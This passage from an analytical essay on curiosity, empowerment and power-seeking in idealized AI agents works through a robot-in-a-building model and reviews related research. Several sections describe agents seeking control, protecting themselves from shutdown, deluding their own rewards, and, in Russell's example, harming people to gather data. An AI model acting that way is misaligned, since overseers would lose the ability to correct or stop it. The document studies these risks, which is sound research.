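Future learnability usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly. The method of Sun and colleagues has to consider every sequence of actions and observations. With five actions, ten possible observations and a horizon of six steps, there are about 15.6 billion sequences. They show that repeated approximate planning works well when there are finitely many states and the agent can see which one it is in. The problem is harder still if the agent considers every computable environment. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approach a nearly optimal choice through successive guesses, but nobody can tell when its current guess is good enough.

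Some practical methods, such as *MaxInfoRL* (2024), still try to maximize information gain. A substitute that takes less computation is prediction error, which rewards an agent for observations that it predicted badly. If we measure the error as −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what it saw, this is the score of Orseau's Shannon agent, and it has the same weakness. For a Bayesian agent with a finite set of possible observations, the error is never smaller than the amount the agent learns, so a small error is good evidence that the agent has learned little. The error can be larger than that amount, however, and a large error may mean only that the world is random. When the coin from the pocket lands tails, the error is 2 bits and the divergence is 1 bit. When it lands heads, they are 0.415 and 0.082 bits.

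Another substitute is novelty, which rewards an agent for reaching states it hasn't visited before. It can work well when each new state holds something to find. Cohen and colleagues say that good exploration in a grid world only requires visiting new states. In their 20-by-20 grids, Inq did better than Thompson sampling, which picks one plausible environment at a time and acts as if it were the true one. They think this is because Inq always had a reason to visit new squares, while the Thompson sampling agent moved at random whenever the environment it had picked put the reward too far away to plan for.

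Novelty can overstate or understate how much an agent has left to learn. In a conversation, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the other person never returns to exactly the same state, so every reply is new even if it teaches the agent nothing. An agent can also have more to learn in a familiar place. If the dispenser in Aslanides's maze gives a reward 75% of the time, an agent on the right square gets nothing a quarter of the time. A single visit therefore can't rule a square out, and the agent has to stay for a few more steps, which bring no reward for novelty.

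The same problem arises when researchers use the number of places visited to judge how well an agent has learned. Aslanides ran KL-KSA for 200 steps with two versions of Θ. When the only unknown was which square held the single dispenser, the agent visited an average of 77% of the squares it could reach. When every square might separately hold a dispenser, it visited 99%. The first agent scored lower on coverage even though, in many runs, it stopped exploring because it had already learned everything in its Θ.

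## When wanting to learn leads an agent to seek control

A locked gate across Aslanides's maze would have kept the second agent from getting some information. So even though the agent cared only about learning, it would have had a reason to keep the gate open. A simple model of a building shows when an agent like this has such a reason.

### A building full of unread cards

Suppose a robot has an accurate floor plan of the building it lives in. Each room contains a card with a 0 or a 1 on it, with equal probability and independently of the other cards. The robot can read a card only when it is in the same room. At each step it can stay where it is or go through a door, and every door it can open works in both directions. Θ is the list of numbers on all the cards.

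Suppose the robot can reach n rooms, counting the one it is in, and hasn't read any of the cards in them. It can't learn anything about the other rooms, and the n cards hold one bit each, so its future learnability can't exceed n bits. It can also learn all n bits if its horizon is long enough. A set of n − 1 doors is enough to link n rooms, and a walk that passes through each of these doors once in each direction visits every room. The robot therefore needs fewer than 2n steps, including one to read the card in the room where it starts. With a horizon at least that long:

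L = n bits

The robot's moves are reliable, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of rooms it could be in at the end of the horizon. It can get to any of the n rooms in at most n − 1 moves and wait there, so with the same long horizon:

Empowerment = log₂ n bits

The cards don't add to this, because no action affects what a card says.

Since log₂ n rises with n, the two measures rank positions in the same order. POWER ranks them in that order too. If each room is worth a random number of points between 0 and 1, a patient robot can go to the best room and stay there, so as γ approaches 1, POWER approaches n/(n + 1), which also rises with n.

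Now suppose the robot has a key to a door with 16 rooms behind it. If it loses the key, it can reach only the four rooms on its own side.

| | Reachable rooms | Future learnability | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the key | 20 | 20 bits | 4.3 bits | 0.95 |
| Loses the key | 4 | 4 bits | 2 bits | 0.80 |

A robot whose only goal is to learn and one whose only goal is to keep its options open will both keep the key away from open drains and refuse to lend it to anyone who might not return it, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching them.

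The two robots can still choose differently when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose each can have either certain access to 10 rooms or a coin toss that gives access to 20 rooms on heads and 4 on tails. The first robot takes the toss because it gives an average of 12 bits to learn, against 10 for the certain option. The second takes the 10 rooms because they give 3.32 bits of empowerment, against an average of 3.16 for the toss. They differ because every extra room adds a full bit of learning but adds less empowerment than the room before. Two agents that rank positions the same way are therefore guaranteed to make the same choices only when they know where each choice will lead.

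### What the agreement depends on

Besides the map, the two-way doors and the long horizon, the model makes four assumptions about learning:

- The robot has to act in order to learn. If a loudspeaker read out all 20 cards, the robot could learn everything without leaving its room, and the key would be no help.
- There is something to learn wherever the robot can go. If the 16 rooms behind the door were empty, the key would still add 2.3 bits of empowerment, but it would add no learning. The same is true if every card is a copy of the same card, because the robot can then read it anywhere.
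- Learning one thing does not use up another. If reading a card set off a sprinkler that ruined the card next door, the robot would have to decide which cards to lose, and we could no longer work out how much it could learn by counting rooms.
- The robot is far from finished. The key is worth 16 bits of learning at first, 8 bits when the robot has read half the cards behind the door, and nothing when it has read them all. It is worth 2.3 bits of empowerment throughout.

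The horizon matters for a similar reason. A robot with only three steps left can read at most three cards. It can probably find three on its own side of the door, so it may lose nothing by giving up the key.

The key is worth keeping even if the rooms hold different amounts of information. The 20 rooms the robot can reach with the key include the 4 it can reach without it, so the robot can always behave as if it had lost the key. Having the key therefore can't lower either future learnability or empowerment. Tarsney uses the same kind of inclusion to argue that survival is useful. Counting rooms is less reliable, because the count can mislead when neither set of rooms includes the other. For example, given a choice between a wing of ten rooms with one card each and a two-room archive with fifty cards, a robot that wants to learn goes to the archive, while one that wants options goes to the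 wing.

### Staying alive

A broken robot can't read any cards, so an agent that wants to learn has a reason to survive. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compared four idealized agents to examine whether such an agent behaves just like one that wants only to survive. One maximizes reward, one tries to reach a fixed goal, one tries to predict its observations correctly, and one seeks knowledge.

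Each agent first gets a delusion box, a device that lets it rewrite its observations before it receives them. The reward seeker sets the box to show the highest possible reward forever. It does this once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), or sooner, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is one half, the threshold is two-thirds. The goal seeker uses the box to produce the observations that count as success, once that is quicker than doing the work. The predictor sets the box to a sequence it can predict perfectly, so it no longer sees the world.

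The knowledge seeker has no lasting use for the box, because it already knows whatever it would write there. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, Orseau explains that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge. He suspected that knowledge seeking might be the only non-trivial aim with this property, but he accepted that one could call the 2011 agent's tendency to seek noise a kind of self-delusion.

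An agent that can satisfy itself with a box needs only to be left alone with it. A knowledge seeker needs more control over the world, because it needs access to whatever it hasn't yet learned.

Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by letting the environment overwrite their programs. An agent dies when its program is replaced by one that no longer pursues its aim. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which scores 1 at every step if its original program is intact and 0 if it is not. In a simplified case, they argue that a reward seeker with a delusion box has the same best policy as the survival agent. The box supplies full reward as long as the program is intact, so the agent only has to keep it intact. The predictor is in a similar position, except that it needs to watch the world for threats, which leads to prediction errors.

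The knowledge seeker also protects its program, because a replacement wouldn't choose informative actions. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous", but they argue that it is not just a survival agent. Their argument uses a simpler, related agent that scores a point whenever an observation surprises it. To be equivalent to a survival agent, this agent would have to be surprised at every step at which its program was intact. But although it needs an intact program to be surprised, it can keep its program intact and still observe nothing surprising. For example, a robot in a sealed vault with a permanent power supply would survive without learning anything.

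The survival agent explores only when exploring helps it stay safe. Ring and Orseau describe a world in which one action deletes the agent's program for a single step and then restores it. Once the survival agent thinks this world is probable enough, it never takes the action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with supporting arguments, and several cover only special cases. The building example shows exactly how learning differs from surviving. Suppose the robot has four unread rooms and no key. The key lies on a ledge, and the robot has a 60% chance of falling and breaking permanently if it tries to fetch the key.

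- The robot that wants options has 2 bits of empowerment if it stays. If it tries for the key, it expects 0.4 × 4.3 = 1.7 bits, so it stays.
- The robot that wants to learn reads its four cards first. After that, staying safe would gain it nothing, while trying for the key would gain it 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 bits on average, so it goes.

The second robot would go even if its chance of success were one in a thousand, provided that information still counts if the robot doesn't live to use it. An agent that wants only to learn therefore protects itself while it can still learn safely, and then takes risks that an agent that wants to survive would refuse.

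### Avoiding traps

An agent can also lose control without dying. If the robot falls into a dark pit that it can't climb out of, its program still runs, but it will never read another card. Its future learnability is then zero, so by jumping in it would gain only what it learns on the way down. This is why the KL agent of Orseau and colleagues avoids inescapable traps even though its goal doesn't include freedom or safety.

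The pit would be attractive if "knowledge" meant the ability to predict one's own future. In the MIRI interview, Orseau says that an agent whose aim is to predict everything that will happen to it might jump into a trap on purpose, because its observations there would always be the same and it would predict them all correctly. The knowledge seeker does not value this kind of predictability. If the robot jumps into the pit with 20 cards unread, it can predict its own future perfectly but still has 20 bits of uncertainty about Θ.

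However, the KL agent avoids a trap only if it expects to learn more elsewhere. In the hall between the library and the workshop, it would walk into the library and let the door lock, which was also the best choice for the robot without an inventory.

The agent also has to suspect that the trap is there. Exploring enough to find out can be fatal. Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove a general result about this danger for reward-seeking agents in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

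### When knowledge brings control

Learning can also give an agent control that it didn't set out to get. *Active Inference* describes a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, and a cue at the foot of the T shows which one. The agent can go left, right or to the cue. It can't leave an arm once it enters, so it sees the same thing from then on.

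The paper calculates the agent's empowerment one step ahead. At the start, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one option. Going to the cue is the other, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Once the agent has seen the cue, it can choose the cheese, the shock or the cue again, which raises its empowerment to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. If it enters an arm without seeing the cue, its empowerment is zero. Seeing the cue doesn't change the maze, but it lets the agent choose the cheese, which it could previously reach only by luck.

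The size of this effect depends on what counts as an observation. In the standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position. Left and right then lead to different observations from the start, so empowerment is already at its maximum and the cue can't raise it, even though the cue is just as useful for finding the cheese. The paper therefore suggests measuring empowerment only over observations that the agent has preferences about.

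It is less clear that curiosity would lead an agent to the cue. The paper gives the cue an information gain of 1 bit and the two arms a gain of 0, because its model treats the outcome in an arm as a new random event. But if Θ is the location of the cheese, an agent that goes left and gets a shock learns that the cheese is on the right, which is the same bit it would have gained from the cue. If the agent wanted to know only this, it would have no reason to prefer the cue. It would have to like cheese, or want to learn something else afterward that the trap would prevent it from learning.

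### The claim that curiosity itself seeks power

The robot in the building values control only as a means of learning. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make the stronger claim that power-seeking can come directly from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open, even when power brings no immediate reward advantage. They warn that this applies even to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

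Hayashi and Takahashi's argument starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it. A more practical variant, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own behavior instead of searching through every possible plan. In their notation, π* is the policy that earns the most reward and ζ is Self-AIXI's prediction of its own behavior. Their version of Self-AIXI includes a penalty, the KL divergence from ζ to π*, which is zero when the two match.

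They reinterpret this penalty as part of empowerment. Empowerment is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so researchers often estimate it by training a model to look at where an agent ended up and guess which actions took it there. For any given way of choosing actions, the estimate works out as:

Estimate = mutual information between actions and results − error of the guesses

This estimate is called variational empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi substitute π* for the correct answer and ζ for the model's guess, so the error term becomes Self-AIXI's penalty. The penalty shrinks to zero as the agent learns to act optimally, and they conclude that the agent has maximized its empowerment.

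The substitution is doubtful, because the guess in the formula works backward from a result to the actions that caused it, while a policy works forward from the agent's history to its next action. Even if we accept the substitution, the conclusion does not follow, because reducing the error makes the estimate more accurate without increasing the mutual information. When the error is zero, the estimate equals the mutual information, which may still be small.

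For example, suppose the only reward in the building is in a closet whose door locks behind the robot. The best policy for getting reward is to go into the closet and stay there. As the robot learns this, ζ approaches π* and the penalty disappears. The robot then behaves optimally with 0 bits of empowerment.

The convergence proof doesn't concern an agent that seeks only information either. It shows that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's, provided that the true environment is among those the agent considers. Both agents seek reward and explore because information helps them get it. Hayashi and Takahashi relate AIXI's objective to active inference, a theory in which agents act both to get the observations they prefer and to reduce uncertainty, but the agent they describe still seeks reward. The paper includes no experiments, and the remark about the AI scientist appears in its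 conclusions without a separate proof.

Hayashi and Takahashi also describe an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward. One offers many actions and partial knowledge, and the other offers fewer actions and less information. They say an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent, while an empowerment seeker would choose the first region. That is true of an empowerment seeker by definition, but the example doesn't show what a curious agent would do if the option with more control offered less to learn. Suppose our robot can have either 20 rooms whose cards it has already read or 4 rooms whose cards it hasn't. The 20 rooms give it 4.3 bits of empowerment and nothing to learn, while the 4 rooms give it 2 bits of empowerment and 4 bits to learn, so a purely curious robot chooses the 4 rooms.

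The building example shows why the warning about AI scientists may still be right. An AI scientist with thousands of open questions is like the robot with 16 unread rooms behind the door, and needs to keep its instruments, funding and access to data. It would have no use for them once it had answered its questions, whereas an agent that valued empowerment for its own sake would hold on to them forever.

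### Whether agents pursue what is useful to them

Even when control would help an agent learn, the agent may not seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.

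Thorstad argues that the first claim doesn't imply the second, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Goal Pursuit also doesn't specify how much power agents would pursue. People who fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity need a much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

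The idealized knowledge seeker has only one goal, so this objection doesn't apply to it. If taking a key from a guard would let it read one more card, it has no other goal that would count against taking the key. But this also makes it a poor guide to the systems people build, which may have aims besides curiosity.

Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system has the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible. It gives tumors to every living person because this is the quickest way to test its drugs. The system takes control of people's bodies in order to get information. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, whether it would do this, and it refused because of the harm to people. This is good evidence that the model could recognize the conflict when someone pointed it out, but weaker evidence about what a system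 would do in the middle of a long research project if nobody asked.

Thorstad also objects to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which say that for most goals an agent does better by keeping its options open, and therefore by avoiding shutdown. Suppose that instead of shutting an agent down, we offer it Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that for most goals the agent does better by going in. Perhaps agents really would go in, which would give us an easy way to make them harmless. Or perhaps a sensible agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same, in which case we can't infer much from counting states about whether it would resist shutdown.

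Dreamland also shows that having more options doesn't always mean having more to learn. If it has 1,024 states and the robot knows exactly what each is like, it offers 10 bits of empowerment but nothing to learn. A robot that wants options would leave its 20 rooms for Dreamland, while one that wants to learn would stay out as long as it had a card left to read.

Thorstad also objects that "most goals" means most ways of shuffling an agent's values among the possible outcomes, and training doesn't shuffle an agent's values at random. Thorstad would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, for example, and that preference isn't a matter of luck. This is a fair criticism of predictions that rest on counting goals, but it doesn't apply to the argument about the key, which starts with one stated goal, learning, and works out what would serve it.

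Tarsney has given the best reply so far to the gap between usefulness and pursuit, in response to an earlier paper of Thorstad's, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility, where the utility function ranks final outcomes and can reflect any number of goals. A dislike of robbery can be part of it, along with a use for money. Since we don't know the function, Tarsney treats it as a random draw that doesn't favor any outcome in advance, and proves two results about an agent that has to choose between two positions:

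- If one position offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it.
- If it also extends the other position's range in every direction, so that the agent could do at least slightly better whatever it wanted, the agent is practically certain to choose it. It will also accept some cost or risk to get there.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may come close to meeting the second condition, because they help with almost any goal.

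Under these conditions, agents do pursue what is useful to them, including agents with many goals. But the conditions don't cover Thorstad's bank example. Someone who robs the bank gains many possible futures but loses every future in which the robbery never happened, so neither choice keeps open every future that the other does. A robot that already has the key may lose nothing it values by keeping it. But if the guard has the key, taking it is like robbing the bank, because it rules out the futures in which the robot left the guard alone. A robot with goals besides learning may prefer those futures.

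Tarsney tries a looser standard for such cases, on which one range of possibilities counts as larger than another if relabeling the outcomes could make it include the other. The result is weaker, since the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger range but in some cases no more likely. Tarsney expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that could bring about almost anything would give up very little to gain that power.

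Near-absolute power over people could still have drawbacks for a curious agent. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might close off options, because it could leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. It could also limit learning, since an agent that wants to know how people live when nobody controls them can't find out by watching people it controls.

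## Learning without control, and control without learning

In the building full of cards, every extra room gave the robot both more to learn and more places to go. That was because of the layout. In other worlds, an agent can have plenty to learn and nowhere to go, or the reverse.

Csaky uses two simple worlds to prove that neither learning nor control guarantees the other. In the first, a hidden fact Z is equally likely to have any of 2ⁿ values. The agent sees Z before its first action, and none of its actions has any effect, so it learns n bits and has 0 bits of empowerment. In the second, the agent never sees Z, but it can freely set m switches that are unrelated to Z. It can bring about 2ᵐ different results, so it has m bits of empowerment, but it learns nothing about Z. Both n and m can be as large as we like.

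An astronomer can learn what a distant star is made of from its light, but nothing she does affects the star. She can still choose where to point her telescope. If she knows that one patch of sky is bright and another is dark, she can decide which she will see, which gives her some empowerment over her observations. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures empowerment over observations by default, while Csaky defines separate versions for observations and for the state of the world. If she had only a camera bolted to the roof, she would have 0 bits of empowerment on both versions, but she would still learn something on every clear night.

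The owner of a fully mapped hedge maze has control without learning. She can walk to any square but, like the robot in Dreamland, has nothing left to learn about the layout. If a visitor drops a ring somewhere in the maze, Θ can include the ring's position, and her options become useful for learning again.

Maximizing control can also keep an agent from learning something it could have learned. Csaky calculated what an agent would do if it could either inspect a hidden 4-bit fact or set an unrelated 8-bit display. An agent that maximized empowerment set the display. It then succeeded only 6.2% of the time at a task that required the hidden fact, which is the rate expected from guessing among 16 possibilities. Csaky's own method counts control over something only if changing it could help the agent learn the fact or do the task, and an agent using it succeeded every time. Csaky designed the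 example to make empowerment fail, so it doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

Csaky also identifies a condition under which learning does require control. Suppose the telescope is under a closed dome that never opens on its own. The astronomer can't learn anything about the star unless she can open the dome, so she needs more than 0 bits of empowerment over the dome. But she only needs to be able to open it. The ability to paint it any of a thousand colors would give her more empowerment but wouldn't help her learn about the star. If a timer opens the dome every night, she needs no control over it.

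### Five rooms in a row, or one room out of eight

We can compare the two aims by giving the robot a choice between two layouts. In the corridor, a moving walkway carries it past five open rooms, each with an unread card that says 0 or 1. The robot reads every card, and nothing it does changes where the walkway takes it, so its future learnability is 5 bits and its empowerment is 0 bits.

In the fork, the robot stands in front of eight doors, each leading to a room with one unread card. It has to go through one door, which then locks permanently. It can end up in any of eight rooms, so its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but it will read only one card, so its future learnability is 1 bit.

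A robot that maximizes future learning takes the corridor, while one that maximizes its options takes the fork. When each place has a random reward, POWER is also higher for the fork (0.89) than for the corridor (0.5).

The two aims disagree because options count all the branches, while learning comes only from the path the robot takes. The seven rooms that it doesn't enter contribute to its empowerment, since it could have entered any of them, but it never reads their cards. We can therefore change one quantity without changing the other:

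| Layout | Future learnability | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor past 5 rooms, one card each | 5 bits | 0 bits |
| Corridor past 50 rooms, one card each | 50 bits | 0 bits |
| One-way fork to 8 rooms, one card each | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| One-way fork to 16 rooms, one card each | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| One-way fork to 8 rooms, one of which is known to have 20 cards | 20 bits | 3 bits |

If the doors of the eight-room fork worked in both directions, the robot could read all eight cards in 15 steps, going back to the hall between visits. Its future learnability would rise from 1 bit to 8, while its empowerment would hardly change. The two aims agreed in the building with two-way doors because the robot could eventually visit every branch on a single path.

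Only the card reduces the robot's uncertainty about Θ. If the robot picks a door at random, we have 4 bits of uncertainty about where it will be and what it will read, 3 about the room and 1 about the card. But the robot chose the door, so it learns nothing from finding itself in the room behind it.

### Plasticity and its trade-off with empowerment

In the corridor, all the information flows from the world to the robot. Abel and colleagues use plasticity to measure this kind of flow, although they count only the information that affects what the agent does. The formula is the one for closed-loop empowerment with actions and observations exchanged:

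Plasticity = I(O₁…Oₙ → A₁…Aₙ) = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

Plasticity measures how much the past observations reveal about the next action Aᵢ, at each step i, beyond what the earlier actions already revealed. A music box that plays the same tune whatever happens around it has zero plasticity. A robot that waves left when someone deals a red card and right when the card is black has about one bit of plasticity per card.

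The formulas for plasticity and empowerment mirror each other, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob, in which each player is the other's environment. The influence of Bob's bets on Alice's play is both Bob's empowerment and Alice's plasticity. If Bob has more chips, he can make more kinds of bet, so he can influence Alice more and she can respond in more ways.

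The tension that Abel and colleagues found between the two quantities takes the form of a limit on their sum. Over the same n steps:

Empowerment + plasticity ≤ n log₂ k

Here k is the number of possible actions or possible observations, whichever is smaller. An agent that reaches the limit for one quantity has none of the other.

Abel and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The mouse can move to a neighboring room or pull the lever, and it sees only whether the light in its own room is on. In the room at the far left, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on. The lever is more likely to work in each room further to the right, and at the far right the mouse fully controls the light. Abel and colleagues say that plasticity is highest at the left end and empowerment at the right, with a gradual trade-off in between.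 The light has only two states, so it can carry at most one bit of information per step, and the more of that information the mouse determines, the less can come from the coin toss.

Csaky derives a similar limit for an agent whose actions and observations share one connection of limited capacity. It is like using a walkie-talkie, where you can't listen while talking. The agent can escape the limit by using a connection with more capacity or separate connections for acting and observing.

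Plasticity is a poor measure of learning because it counts responses to noise, so these limits don't show that learning and control compete in general. If the mouse knows that the coin is fair, it learns nothing about the coin by watching the light, but it can still have high plasticity by reacting to every change. To prove that an agent can reach the limit, Abel and colleagues describe one that receives random symbols and copies each one back.

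In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, an agent that maximized plasticity chose between two rooms in a small grid. Its moves worked perfectly in one room, while every move in the other took it to a random square. It went to the random room, even though the program already had the exact probabilities for every move and so had no fixed laws to learn. In a smaller test with two states and two actions, the agent ended up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. This agent resembles the entropy-seeking agents that stopped to watch random symbols more than it resembles KL-KSA, which ignored them.

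An agent can also learn without plasticity. Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because the observations couldn't have turned out differently. The building is deterministic because its cards never change, so a robot that doesn't know what is written on them can learn 20 bits with zero plasticity. Abel and colleagues suggest that a version of plasticity based on the agent's memory or beliefs, instead of its actions, would deal with this problem.

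The bound also applies only when both quantities cover the same stretch of time. Abel and colleagues point out that an agent could alternate between periods of high empowerment and periods of high plasticity. For example, a biologist can spend Monday setting up an experiment and Tuesday reading the results, which exist only because of the control she had on Monday.

Another reason the bound doesn't set learning against open options is that it limits the influence an agent actually exerts, while open options depend on what the agent could do. By Abel and colleagues' own description, a light that nobody touches follows the coin in every room. A mouse in the far right room could therefore leave the lever alone and learn as much about the coin as it would at the far left, while still being able to take control of the light whenever it wanted. Abel and colleagues say that a mouse that always stays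 in the far right room can't learn about the coin, but that is true only if it keeps pulling the lever.

### Does wanting options make an agent learn?

An agent that tries to keep its options open might still learn a lot, because it needs to know how its actions affect the world. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) describe a disagreement about this in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*. In 2010, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that programs maximizing empowerment had started with an accurate model of their world, and suggested that empowerment gives an agent no motive to build one. Salge and colleagues later speculated that empowerment could provide that motive, because an agent needs an accurate model to control what it will observe.

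Massari and colleagues compared three agents in small grid worlds that gave a reward only for completing the task. The first agent learned from this reward alone. The second, a "curious" agent, got an extra reward for novelty, measured by how poorly its neural network compressed each view. The third trained two networks to predict its next view, and only one of them received the agent's latest action as an input. It got an extra reward when that network predicted better than the other, since this suggested that its actions affected what it saw. The table shows the average number of steps each agent took to learn to complete the task reliably, with runs that never succeeded counted as ten million steps.

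| World | Task reward only | Curious | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms in a row | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Key and locked door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Corridor with a key and a ball | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The empowerment-inspired agent beat the curious one in the corridor but lost to it in the three rooms. In the world with the locked door, the differences were not statistically significant until Massari and colleagues removed one unusual run, after which the curious agent was the fastest. They conclude that empowerment may encourage exploration but call for more research. The experiment doesn't settle the original disagreement, because it measured how soon the agents could complete a task, which may not reflect the accuracy of their models.

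*What Is Worth Representing?* measures accuracy directly. Simulated agents had to work out which of several variables affected which others, and could make 1,000 changes to the variables in each task. At every step, an agent chose which variable to change and whether to read the results on a scale with two, four or eight levels. In the main test, the four-level scale was the most reliable. Each agent got a score from 0 to 1 for how well the causal links it inferred matched the real ones.

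On new tasks, agents that made both choices by empowerment scored 0.120, compared with 0.365 for agents that chose at random and 0.383 for those that used information gain. The empowerment agents did badly because they used the eight-level scale, which was the noisiest, 97% of the time. They favored it because more levels meant more outcomes that they could apparently bring about. True channel capacity falls as noise rises, so part of the failure may come from how the experiment measured empowerment.

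Using empowerment only to choose which variable to change, and a better rule to choose the scale, raised the score to 0.703. With the same rule for the scale, choosing the variable by information gain gave 0.596, and choosing it at random gave 0.507. Empowerment probably did well because changing a variable that affects many others tests many links at once. So an agent that seeks control can end up running informative experiments, though it may still interpret the results badly.

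A result by Csaky helps explain which facts an agent that wants control has reason to learn. Suppose you want to set a counter to zero, but its only button adds one, and it returns to zero after 999. You have to know the current number to know how many times to press. If the counter also has a reset button, you don't need to know the number. In general, an agent needs to distinguish between two situations only if no single plan would work in both. A robot that wants options would therefore find out which of the two mirrored halls it is in, because the same button leads to different rooms in each. It would have no reason to read the cards, because they don't affect where it can go.

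### When there is nothing left to learn

Once the robot that wants to learn has read all 20 cards, it doesn't care whether it keeps the key, so any other reason, however slight, will decide the matter. If carrying the key uses a little battery power and the robot has any reason to save power, it will put the key down, while the robot that wants options would still guard it. The robot that wants to learn is also indifferent to being switched off by then, so it would neither resist nor help someone who wanted to do that. The robot that wants options would resist if it could.

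In practice, a learner may never finish learning. If the cards behind the door are blurred and the robot is only 99% sure of each one, it has 0.081 bits of uncertainty per card, or 1.3 bits for all 16. It still has some reason to keep the key, but much less than when it had all 16 bits to learn. A small memory can also keep a learner from finishing. Csaky proves that an agent can't know more bits than its memory can hold. A robot with 10 bits of memory can't remember 20 cards, so it will always have at least 10 bits to learn or relearn.

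Would the difference between the two aims disappear if the supply of questions were unlimited? Suppose each room has a lamp instead of a card, and each lamp, like the workshop's, has a 10% chance of flipping each hour. The robot can look at one lamp an hour and can move between any two of its rooms in that time. Θ is the state of every lamp at every hour. The robot learns most by visiting the rooms in turn, because it becomes less certain about each lamp while it is away.

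| Rooms the robot can visit | Information gain per hour, in the long run | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.680 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.875 bits | 2 bits |
| 20 | 1.000 bits | 4.3 bits |

The robot never runs out of things to learn, and extra rooms always help it, so it never becomes indifferent to the key. But each extra room helps less than the last, because one look at a lamp can't provide more than one bit. Going from 4 rooms to 20 adds only 0.12 bits an hour. Over a thousand hours that is about 125 bits, so a patient robot would still go to some trouble to keep the key.

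An agent can also find new questions by gaining new abilities. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, defines curiosity as a drive to improve one's predictions, and points out that what an agent can be curious about depends on what it can sense, understand and do. A person a thousand years ago, for example, could hardly have been curious about modern mathematics such as differential topology. If a curious agent's senses, memory or ability to act limit how fast it learns, it should want to improve whichever would help most, as long as the benefit is worth the resources it takes. Csaky therefore expects learning and control to increase together in many tasks, though not all. This is a hypothesis for future experiments, and it would be weakened if predictions improved but control did not.

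Even if Csaky is right, a curious agent would want only the control that helps it learn. Suppose the robot can give up its 20 rooms to be locked forever in a single room with a panel that shows eight independent, equally changeable lamps at once. It would have 0 bits of empowerment there, but it would learn 8 × 0.469 = 3.75 bits an hour, compared with 1 bit an hour if it stayed free. Neither place would run out of things to learn, so a robot that wanted only to learn would choose the locked room.

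## Experiments that destroy what they study

A robot that enters the locked room to watch its eight lamps gives up the other places it could have gone, while an agent that runs a destructive experiment loses the thing it is studying. The paleontologist deciding whether to saw into the only known bone faces this second kind of loss. We can use a few invented numbers to work out when each kind of agent would cut the bone.

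Let Θ contain two facts. The first is whether the bone ever cracked and healed, which is as likely as not, so learning it gives 1 bit. A scan would reveal this without harming the bone. The second is the animal's age at death, which falls into one of four equally likely groups, so learning it gives 2 bits. Only sawing the bone can reveal the age, but the saw would cut through the spot where the crack would be, making a later scan useless.

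While the bone is whole, the paleontologist can display it, lend it to another museum, make a cast of it or keep it in storage. These four uses give him log₂ 4 = 2 bits of options. Sawing the bone leaves him 0 bits, assuming nobody has any use for a sawn bone.

A greedy learner chooses each experiment for the information it gives immediately and ignores how it affects later experiments. Sawing the bone gives 2 bits and scanning it gives only 1, so the greedy learner saws first and has nothing left to scan. A planner that looks two steps ahead also counts what it could learn from the second experiment. Sawing first is then worth 2 + 0 = 2 bits and scanning first is worth 1 + 2 = 3 bits, so the planner scans and then saws. An agent that acts to keep its options open can scan the bone, because scanning leaves all four uses available, but it never saws.

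| Agent | What it does | Learned | Options left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy learner | Saws | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Planner | Scans, then saws | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Option-keeper | Scans, then stores the bone | 1 bit | 2 bits |

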